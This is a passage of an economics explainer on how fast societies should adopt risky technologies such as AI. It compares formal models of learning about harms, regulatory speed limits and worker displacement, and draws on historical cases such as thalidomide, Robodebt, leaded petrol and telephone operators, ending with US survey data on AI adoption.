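| Thalidomide | About 4 years | Yes, once doctors knew | No |
| Robodebt | About 3 months after the full launch | Only by dropping averaging | The debts, but not the distress |
| Late vaccination | Visible mainly through a model | Yes, with earlier supply | No |

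Adoption speed matters most when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose 1,000 people a week start using a harmful product. If the harm becomes obvious after four weeks, 4,000 people will have used it by then. If it takes four years, 208,000 will have. Halving the pace of adoption would spare 2,000 people in the first case and 104,000 in the second. But Robodebt shows that people can keep getting hurt long after the harm is obvious.

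Good implementation can prevent harm that depends on how a technology is used. Health services can keep thalidomide away from pregnant women, but nobody could keep lead away from children while cars were burning it. Organisations have more reason to move quickly when they can reverse their mistakes, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally. Refunds partly reversed the harm from Robodebt, but only after people had lived for years with demands for money they did not owe.

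The people best placed to see a harm often have the least reason to report it. Grünenthal profited from thalidomide, and the Australian officials who understood income averaging had promised savings that depended on it. Benefit recipients complained, but many could not show what was wrong because they could not work out how the agency had calculated their debts. Children harmed by leaded petrol had no symptoms to complain about.

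Even fewer people report the harm done by delay. An official who holds up a useful medicine for a year rarely faces angry families, because no family can know that its relative would have lived. Kelsey, however, received an award from President Kennedy in 1962 for blocking a harmful drug, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits her with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong incapacity. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow, while companies and ministers who have promised results have a reason to be too fast.

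The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them for such faults. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Anyone who knew how casual workers are paid could have found the fault in Robodebt's income averaging by reading the rule.

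## When harms are uncertain, how fast should a society adopt?

Robodebt's flaw was visible in its rule, but leaded petrol's harm to children without symptoms took decades to discover. Economists disagree about how fast a society should adopt a risky technology, largely because they disagree about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger over time, however few people use the technology, and they recommend slow adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns about the harm only by using the technology, and he often recommends fast adoption.

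### Waiting for bad news

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors that have already switched would then want to go back, but some can't, so adoption is partly irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

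| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Belief that a disaster will come at some point | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | Probability that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| α | Output per unit of the new technology's quality (the old technology's is 1) | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
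| gO, gN | Growth rates of the old and new technologies' quality | 2%, and 2.6% or 3.8% |
| ρ | Rate at which people discount the future | 4% |
| q | Logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0 at the start |

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will ever cause one. If μ is the probability that it will, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, each year without one multiplies the odds, μ ÷ (1 − μ), by e^−λ. With λ at about 0.05, a probability of 20% falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and to 8% after twenty.

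Call the qualities of the two technologies QO and QN. A sector that switches gains αQN − QO of output a year. In return it runs a risk of about μλ a year that the disaster arrives, and a probability η of then being stuck. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output, QO, and has the new technology's output minus the damage, (α − δ)QN. A yearly amount that grows at rate g is worth 1 ÷ (ρ − g) times its present size. Switching therefore pays if

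αQN − QO > μλη × [QO ÷ (ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN ÷ (ρ − gN)].

Now divide both sides by QN, write e^−q for QO ÷ QN, and find the damage at which the two sides are equal. This is the threshold L:

(L − α) ÷ (ρ − gN) = (α − e^−q) ÷ (μλη) − e^−q ÷ (ρ − gO).

A sector should switch if its damage δ is below the threshold L. The threshold rises as a disaster seems less likely and as the new technology's advantage grows, so sectors switch in order from least to most dangerous. If every sector faced the same damage, the formula would imply waiting and then switching them all at once. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ and the news about the risk improves slowly.

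The formula gives these shares of sectors for Acemoglu and Lensman's values, as long as no disaster has struck:

| Years without a disaster | Belief in a disaster | Adoption if gN = 2.6% | Adoption if gN = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

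The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it takes about 16 years longer to reach every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's quality, since better tools do more harm when misused. A sector that gets stuck with a faster-growing technology therefore also faces faster-growing damage. A permanent net loss that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today (1 ÷ 0.014) if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%.

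As the harm from a mistake multiplies, the loss from delay stays small, because a society that adopts a year late loses one year's gain and still gets all the later growth.

The result depends on damage being larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the optimal delay.

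The example's timeline also depends on some rather extreme values. Its 3.8% growth rate is just below the 4% discount rate, which is why distant losses weigh so heavily. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. If it started 50% better, then at 2.6% growth the formula implies that 12% of sectors would switch immediately and all would switch within about 29 years instead of 43. There is still a case for some delay, but "40 to 60 years" is not a forecast for AI.

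Private firms adopt too fast in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they bear only part of the damage. In the model's example, a firm in a sector with damage δ bears only the square root of δ, so it bears 2 when the damage is 4. Under this formula, firms would finish adopting about 13 years too early with the slower technology and about 19 years too early with the faster one. A tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

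### If only use reveals the harm

Gans keeps the concern about irreversible harm but changes how people learn about it. In his two-period model, a society chooses a share x of full adoption in the first period and can change it in the second. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. Society multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor, written β here because δ already stands for damage. If the technology is harmful, society finds out in the first period with probability x, which ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

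Take b = 1, d = 4, β = 0.9 and μ = 0.2. Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption yields b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, society keeps the technology if it is safe and drops it if it is harmful, which is worth (1 − μ)b. The total is

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92.

If society did not use the technology in the first period, it would learn nothing before the second and would earn 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The payoff rises linearly from no use to full adoption, so full adoption is best.

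Setting the total above equal to zero gives the highest prior at which adoption is worthwhile:

μ = (1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb) = 1.9 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.39.

Without learning, the limit would be b ÷ d = 0.25. A society that puts the risk at 30%, and so expects to lose from the first period, should still adopt fully because what it learns is worth more than the expected loss. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61. This must be an error, because at a prior of 0.5, which is below that limit, full adoption yields 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55. The corrected limit is lower but still above 0.25, so Gans's argument holds. In the published abstract (2025), Gans also concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption.

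If adoption is irreversible, society cannot go below x in the second period. A harmful technology that has reached a share x will go on costing x(d − b). Adding up the cases gives a total payoff of

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The first part is what adoption yields without learning. The second is the value of the information. Society discovers a harm with probability x, but the discovery can protect only the 1 − x that has not yet adopted. The product x(1 − x) is largest at one half, so information alone would favour adopting halfway. The expected first-period gain pushes the best share above that:

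x = ½ + (b − μd) ÷ [2βμ(d − b)] = 0.5 + 0.2 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.69.

This yields 0.43, against 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for none. The formula printed in the draft gives 0.94, which yields only about 0.40. Full adoption is best only if the prior is below b ÷ [d + β(d − b)], or about 0.15. Above about 0.29, irreversible adoption is not worthwhile at any share.

Gans also works out what happens if society can learn without using the technology, which he calls lab learning. Suppose laboratories would catch half of all harmful technologies during the first period. With the same numbers, the best choices and their payoffs are:

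| How the harm comes to light | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt 69% (0.43) |
| Through laboratories, half the time | Adopt fully (0.65) | Wait (0.45) |

The two camps therefore disagree only about the right-hand column. Even there, with these numbers, waiting is best only if laboratories catch more than about 37% of harms. Gans doubts that they can do so for harms that depend on how people respond, such as misinformation or the disruption of schooling. He thinks laboratories work better for things that behave the same way after release, such as drugs and building materials. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his view that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it.

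### A small test instead of a large bet

In Gans's model, 1% adoption reveals a harm only 1% of the time. Real pilots often detect harms much more reliably, because detection depends on the number of users rather than their share of the population.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow for this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, where the chance of learning rises steeply with the first users and then levels off. Suppose that in Gans's example a test on 1% of users were certain to reveal the harm. Even if adoption is irreversible, testing first and then releasing or withdrawing the technology yields about 0.72, compared with 0.43 from adopting 69% at once. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully at once still yields more, 0.92, because society earns the benefit while it learns.

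Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator either allow release or require a test on a limited group and use the results to decide on a wider release. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. They cite the AI company Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) also recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

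Firms may have their own reasons to test AI before fully deploying it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), by a venture investor, shows that faster expected progress can make a firm put off full deployment if the system it installs today would capture little of the later improvement. A pilot can still be worthwhile now because the firm learns things about its own work that it could not learn by waiting. A firm that delays for this reason is trying to avoid a system that will soon be out of date, so its delay is unrelated to harm to others.

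### Hard limits on use

A regulator who wants gradual adoption has to deal with firms that know more about the technology and care less about the damage. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and from the passage of time. It either bears less of the harm than society does or captures more than its share of the gains.

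Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. Regulators set the cap at the scale they would choose themselves using only their own information, and they adjust it as new information arrives. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing below it.

This rule guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the scale directly. If the firm expands to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops earlier, it must have bad news or expect some, and because it cares less about harm than society does, any reason it has to stop is reason enough for society too. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that no other rule both has this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

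Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), describes what can go wrong under other rules. In the worst case, bad news arrives at just the rate that keeps a firm slightly optimistic as long as none has come. The firm therefore keeps expanding, and the losses to society can have no upper limit.

The guarantee covers the worst case, but securing it can leave society worse off. In Gans's irreversible example, a firm that bears 30% of the damage and knows no more than the regulator will adopt fully, and capping adoption at 69% raises society's payoff from 0.38 to 0.43. If the firm already knows whether the technology is harmful, it will avoid a harmful one without any cap, because the damage it bears, 1.2, is more than the benefit of 1. A cap then only slows down a safe technology, and society's payoff falls from 1.52 to 1.27. The loss in the second case is about five times the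 gain in the first, so a regulator who thought that most firms knew whether their technologies were harmful might reasonably do without a cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

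### How past harms came to light

All these models leave out workers who lose their jobs in the switch, and the harm from those job losses may depend on how fast adoption happens. The models' assumptions about learning are easier to check, because the history of earlier rollouts shows who found the harm and how.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a technology's harms become known over time even if no one uses it fits some cases. Government lawyers had doubts about Robodebt's income averaging before the scheme began, and a test would have caught Phoenix's faults before anyone lost pay. The assumption does not fit thalidomide. The United States kept the drug off the market and learned of its danger from births in countries that had approved it, and a model of a single society includes no other countries to learn from.

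Leaded petrol fits badly with the assumption that an absence of bad news is evidence of safety. It had been on sale for 56 years when Needleman's team found effects in children without symptoms. With Acemoglu and Lensman's parameter values, a planner following the formula would have lowered the estimated probability of disaster from 20% to 1.5% over those years, and would have been most confident just before the study. At 2.6% growth, every sector would have switched to the new technology 13 years before that evidence arrived.

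Choosing a smaller λ to represent slow-moving harms does not solve the problem, because it speeds up adoption in the model. With λ at 1.8% a year, so that a disaster takes about 56 years to arrive on average, the formula has 14% of sectors switching within 20 years, up from 3%. A later disaster is discounted more heavily, and the model includes no damage until it arrives, whereas lead harmed children from the start. Gans's model handles this better because a harmful technology does damage in the first period whether or not anyone notices.

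His assumption that more use means more knowledge also fits some cases. Thalidomide's harms came to light within about four years because it was sold in 46 countries, and Universal Credit's wrong assumptions surfaced when people tried to claim it. But the malformations thalidomide caused were unusually easy to spot. Most harms look like ordinary misfortune, and researchers can detect them only by comparing users with similar non-users. The laptop lottery in Peru and the staggered rollout of Universal Credit made such comparisons possible.

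If everyone adopts at once, no non-users remain for comparison. Suppose, in Gans's reversible example, that the chance of discovering a harm is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of people using the technology. That chance is zero when nobody or everybody uses it and certain when half do. The best share is then about 55%, with a payoff of 0.82, compared with 0.38 for full adoption. This detection rule is invented, but any harm that is hard to tell apart from ordinary bad luck is probably a reason to adopt in stages, even when society could easily reverse course.

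Somebody also has to notice the harm and tell others. Cerner's other customers already knew about the queue that held Spokane's lost orders, and the executives in charge of Phoenix knew of major defects before the launch. Disclosure alone would have exposed these faults, without more time or use. In Gans's example, the payoff from full, reversible adoption falls from 0.92 to 0.65 if people notice only half of the harms that use would otherwise reveal.

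The models also assume that society acts on what it learns. In the reversible example, full adoption is worth 0.92 because society drops a harmful technology after one period. If society kept using it, the payoff would be 0.38. Australian ministers kept Robodebt going for almost three years after newspapers exposed the false debts. A government that responds this slowly should treat its decisions as less reversible than they appear.

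The models do not clearly separate two forms of irreversibility, permanent harm and difficulty in abandoning a technology. Countries could withdraw thalidomide within months, but the children's injuries were permanent. In Gans's terms, use was reversible and d was very large. With record systems and payrolls, it is hard to go back to the old system, and organisations often create this difficulty themselves, as Canada did by eliminating its pay advisers' jobs.

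Acemoglu and Lensman treat η as a fixed feature of each sector, but an organisation can lower it by keeping the old system running and retaining the people who understand it. In Gans's example, being able to go back raises the payoff from 0.43 to 0.92, so that ability is worth up to 0.49, about half the benefit of one period of full use. Canada is paying for this ability by running parallel payrolls while it tests Phoenix's replacement.

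## Does fast adoption hurt workers more than slow adoption?

The models that weigh early adoption against waiting leave out the people who lose their jobs to the technology. A sudden switch might hurt them more than a gradual one, because they all have to look for new work at once. American telephone exchanges provide some of the clearest evidence on sudden switches, because in most smaller cities the telephone company replaced its operators with machines on a single day.

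### The telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, nearly every American telephone call went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect it. By the early 1920s AT&T, which dominated the industry, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. Almost all of the operators were women, and most were 25 or younger. Every new subscriber made switching by hand more complicated, so AT&T began to install equipment that let callers dial calls themselves.

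Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and local newspapers to date each city's switch to dial telephone service. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, where everyone usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. Preparation took two or three years, and the switch itself took a few minutes.

They used census data and difference-in-differences to compare cities that switched with cities that did not. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier. Some of the remaining variation in timing looks arbitrary. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

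After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 of them to the next census, ten years later. They used family trees on a genealogy website to do this, because marriage had changed some women's surnames. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

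The table gives the effect of a switch on operators' chances, in percentage points, ten years after the first census.

| Age at the first census | Still a telephone operator | In any paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |

The effects on paid work in the two younger groups are too small to distinguish from chance. More than half of the women over 25 who lost their jobs as operators seem to have left paid work altogether. Operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of operators whose cities had not switched.

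Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate barely changed, although operator jobs equal to 0.66% of the age group had disappeared. More of them became secretaries, and more of the youngest became waitresses, often for less than operators earned. The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so it does not quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Employment did fall after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

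This evidence compares sudden automation with no automation, so it does not show whether gradual automation would have hurt operators less. Larger cities switched gradually, a few exchanges at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in young women's employment there either, but they traced displaced operators only in the smaller cities. Nationally, the change was also gradual. Only 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. Displaced operators could therefore look for work in another city, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that more of them did move.

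Staff turnover gave the company another way to limit the harm to operators. Up to 40% of them left each year, so a company that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before the switch might have had only about 36% of its original operators left when it happened.

The results still indirectly support slow adoption. The harm fell mainly on women who already had careers as operators, while those who had not yet chosen a job found other work. A slower rollout lets more of the adjustment happen through retirements and the choices of new workers, so fewer people lose their jobs.

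### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, isolates the effect of speed by keeping the number of automated jobs the same and changing only how quickly they go. In his model, a technology eventually automates a share ι of all work, and a is the fraction of that automation that has already happened. Adoption follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, is fastest halfway and then levels off:

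yearly change in a = κ × a × (1 − a).

On this curve, the odds a ÷ (1 − a) grow at the rate κ. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln 81 ÷ κ, or about 4.39 ÷ κ, years. The share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is ικ × a × (1 − a), which peaks at ικ ÷ 4 when a is one half.

Levy Yeyati assumes that full adoption displaces 35% of the workforce (ι = 0.35) and that a tenth of adoption has already happened, so another 31.5% of the workforce would lose their jobs whether adoption is fast or slow.

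| | Slow (κ = 0.30) | Fast (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak job losses, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Total job losses, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 2.5% of the workforce leaving for good on the slow path and 8.2% on the fast one.

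The difference arises because displaced workers have to go through a retraining system that can handle only so many of them. If U is the share of the workforce looking for a way back and Z is the most that the system can place in a year, then the number who find new work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U ÷ Z)).

The 1.26 means that a worker who faced no queue would take about nine and a half months on average. Levy Yeyati's main scenario puts Z at 2.6% of the workforce. When 2% of the workforce is in the queue, about 1.6% get through each year, so the average wait is about 15 months. When 10% is in the queue, only 2.6% get through each year, and the wait is nearly four years. Some people give up and live on disability benefits or retire early. So many displaced workers arrive together that wages fall for a time in the jobs that absorb them, which makes retraining less attractive.

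Each person in the queue slows down everyone else. In the model, one more job loss at the slow path's peak costs society 2.5 years of average earnings. Slightly less than half of that loss falls on the displaced worker, and the rest falls on other people in the queue. Five years after the peak, the loss to others is about a third as large. A firm that automates at the peak doesn't pay for the harm to others, so it has too little reason to wait.

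The fast path also brings the technology's benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it is better overall only if full adoption would raise labour productivity by more than 7.2%. If the aim is to maximise market output, the threshold is 12.0%, because market output doesn't include the value of free time to people who have stopped working. Of the three outside estimates of AI's gains that he considers (1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%), only the largest is above 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%. The two larger estimates come from a 2024 OECD study, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the gain may well be bigger. But more capable AI would probably also automate more work, which would raise the threshold.

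### What the model takes from data and what it assumes

If one assumes a logistic curve, the length of the transition and the peak rate of job loss follow from the algebra. The other results depend on calibration, or choosing a model's numbers so that it matches known facts.

The 8.0% is one of those known facts, not a prediction. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model until the slow path matched the share of recently displaced Americans who had left the labour force in a January 2024 survey. That survey interviewed people once, so it cannot show who had left for good. Nobody knows how crowded the routes back to work were at the time.

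The 26.0% depends on how readily people stop looking for work when their prospects worsen. Levy Yeyati based this on Robert Valletta's study of Americans who had been out of work for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. Ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit reduced their chance of leaving the labour force in a given month by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%. Levy Yeyati assumed that a quarter of this response reflects permanent exits.

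The model's most important number, the capacity of the retraining system, is a guess. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak job losses on the slow path and says that nobody has measured it. The main federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, far fewer than 2.6% of the workforce, but it is only one of many routes back to work. The share of work that AI will eventually automate is also an assumption. If that share is 25% instead of 35%, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. If it is 45%, the required gain rises to 9.9%.

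The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If displaced workers share any resource that cannot grow quickly, such as trainers or vacancies, bunching the job losses together will lengthen the wait. However, the model also assumes that job losses track adoption smoothly, and *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how they might not. Better AI can replace workers a few at a time where firms mix people and machines, but where firms are either all human or all machine, a small further improvement can make the all-human firms uncompetitive at the same time. Steady progress in AI might therefore cause a gradual rise in unemployment and then a spike. A government that slowed adoption to a steady pace could still face a sudden wave of job losses.

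### Workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker whose income will recover in a few years would like to borrow in the meantime, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that this can lead firms to automate faster than is efficient, even before considering inequality.

As an invented example, suppose automating a workplace reduces output by $10,000 this year, while people retrain, and raises it by $11,000 next year. The firm's shareholders are well off and discount next year's money by 4%, so the gain is worth $10,577 to them today and the firm goes ahead. Now suppose displaced workers bear half the cost and receive half the gain. They can't borrow, and they need $1.25 next year to make up for each dollar they lose now. Their half of the gain is worth $4,400 to them today, and the shareholders' half is worth $5,288 to the shareholders.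 The total is $9,688, less than the $10,000 cost. The two groups together would have been better off if the firm had waited until the workers had found new jobs.

In Beraja and Zorzi's quantitative model, the best policy slows automation considerably while workers are moving to new jobs and does not slow it afterwards. The gain is equivalent to a rise in consumption of about 4%, or about 6% if the government also values a more equal distribution. Giving each affected worker $10,000 produces a smaller gain, because it does not cover several years of low income. The case for slowing automation assumes that displaced workers cannot borrow enough and that the government cannot fix this directly. If it could lend or give them enough to live on until their incomes recovered, firms would no longer automate too fast.

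### Taxing a technology or slowing its progress

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) reach a similar recommendation in *Optimal Gradualism*. They estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in routine jobs, which machines can most easily take over, moved to other work each year. At that rate, half of them would take about 26 years to leave. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then phased out.

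They apply the same reasoning to Colombia, which cut its tariffs steeply over two years starting in 1990. Workers in the industries that lost protection moved to other jobs at a rate of about 3% a year, so the best policy would have left a quarter of the original tariff in place in 2000. Cuts as fast as Colombia's would have made sense only if workers had moved at about 20% a year. Tariff cuts hurt workers in the same way new technology does, because their old jobs pay less and new ones take years to find.

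However, Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower technological progress itself, either in routine work or in a separate analysis of Chinese imports. A small tax deters only firms that would have gained little from automating, so society loses little output, and the government can redistribute the revenue. Slower progress also keeps the technology from firms that would have gained a lot from it, and raises no revenue. An argument for taxing AI for a few years therefore doesn't justify slowing AI research, which would need other reasons, such as the risk of irreversible harm.

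### A sudden gain and a seven-year gain

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) also compares two speeds, and finds that a fairly modest slowdown removes most of the damage. In the model, AI becomes 50% more efficient in its use of computing power, and firms need fewer hours of paid work for the products they already sell. Firms can't immediately sell more, because finding customers and setting up distribution takes time. Eventually they expand, and entrepreneurs launch new products that need staff.

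| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in hired hours | 4.58% | 0.23% |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.23% | 0.10% |
| Hours back to normal | After 3.0 years | After 6.8 years |
| Hired hours after 15 years | +0.32% | +0.32% |

Hours take longer to recover on the gradual path, but they fall much less. If we treat each dip as a triangle, workers would lose about 7% of one year's hours in total from the sudden gain and about 0.8% from the gradual one. The gradual loss is smaller because new demand has time to grow while the savings arrive. If firms could expand at once, even a sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07%.

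This result looks much more reassuring than Levy Yeyati's, but it comes from a model with far less automation. The sudden gain in Esposito and Zhang's model saves under 5% of paid hours, while in Levy Yeyati's nearly a third of the workforce loses its jobs. Esposito and Zhang's seven-year path is also nearly as fast as Levy Yeyati's fast path, going from 10% to 90% of the gain in about five years rather than 4.4. A transition of about five years could therefore be harmless if AI takes over a twentieth of the work, but overwhelm the retraining system if it takes over a third. The harm depends on how many jobs are lost per year, so nobody can say how fast is too fast without estimating how much work AI will eventually do.

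Esposito and Zhang also treat all households as a single household that adjusts its hours as wages change. Nobody in the model loses a career or gives up looking for work, so it can't reproduce what happened to the older telephone operators. American payroll data up to early 2026 rule out the sudden case, but the researchers say they can't distinguish the gradual case from no effect.

### The price of delay and the alternatives to it

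Slowing adoption delays the gains for everyone, including low-paid workers who would benefit from cheaper goods and higher wages. On Levy Yeyati's slow path, the gains arrive about six years later on average than on the fast one. If full adoption would raise productivity by 10%, that delay loses output equal to about 60% of one year's total, before discounting. This is why a large enough gain makes the fast path better in his model, despite three times as many permanent exits. His calculation counts a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same as a dollar gained by anyone else. People who think a lost career matters more than slightly cheaper goods for many others should require a gain larger than 7.2% before accepting the fast path.

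Expanding the retraining system could make fast adoption less harmful without giving up its gains. Levy Yeyati estimates that doubling the number of people the system can place each year would cut the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path from 7.2% to 3.4%. It would also cut the harm that one more job loss does to others in the queue by about three-quarters. He does not subtract the cost of the extra capacity, and a government would have to build it before the wave of job losses arrives. If capacity instead grew by 5% a year, the required productivity gain would fall only to 6.5%.

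Retraining also has to work, and Beraja and Zorzi note that evaluations of retraining programmes have found mixed results. A randomised trial by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, which Levy Yeyati cites, found that helping some job seekers can keep others from getting jobs they would otherwise have got.

Better insurance is the other main alternative. Valletta's finding suggests that longer benefits keep some people looking for work who would otherwise give up. Lehr and Restrepo accept that payments aimed at displaced workers would be better than a tax on the technology, because they would not discourage its use. But they object that it is hard in practice to tell a worker who lost a job to a machine from one who lost it for ordinary reasons. Telling them apart should be easier when a whole occupation disappears on a known date, as it did for the telephone operators, than when AI takes over some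 of the tasks in thousands of different jobs.

The telephone companies knew which operators they were displacing and asked local businesses to hire them. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 had work, including 18 who were back with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

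## What do past rollouts let us forecast about AI?

How many workers AI displaces each year depends partly on how fast it spreads, and American surveys give very different estimates of that speed. Researchers can count the people who use AI, the firms that report using it, or the firms that have reorganized their work around it, as manufacturers eventually reorganized factories around electric motors.

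| What researchers count | Latest US figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it at work every day | 12% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 19.8% | May 2026 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Firms that have rebuilt work around AI | No reliable count | |

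### People who use it

In a quarterly survey of a representative sample of American adults, the share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). The share using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

By this measure AI has spread faster than the computer did. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, the team's first results put the share of adults who had used generative AI at nearly 40%. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). But early computer users had to buy an expensive machine, while many AI tools cost little or nothing and run on devices people already own. The comparison also depends on what counts as use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calculates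 that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans, counting only weekly users.

Most use is still light. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of users use these tools every week but only a quarter, or about 15% of adults, use them every day. Bick and colleagues also showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

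Growth in use at work is also slower than the comparison with computers suggests. On the logistic curve that Levy Yeyati used to model job losses, a rise from 33% to 45% of workers in 21 months implies that adoption takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%, almost exactly as in Levy Yeyati's slow path. But this estimate relies on two points, and the first third of workers took up AI much faster than the curve allows. Workers can also use AI without losing work to it, so we can't tell from these figures how fast jobs will disappear.

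### Firms that report using it

The Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The old question had missed uses such as marketing and accounting, so the jump did not mean that adoption had surged.

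By early May 2026, 19.8% of US firms used AI. The share was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that most firms that don't use AI say it does not apply to their operations.

The 78% in the table comes from a different survey, of senior executives, and measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and that the largest firms adopt AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%.

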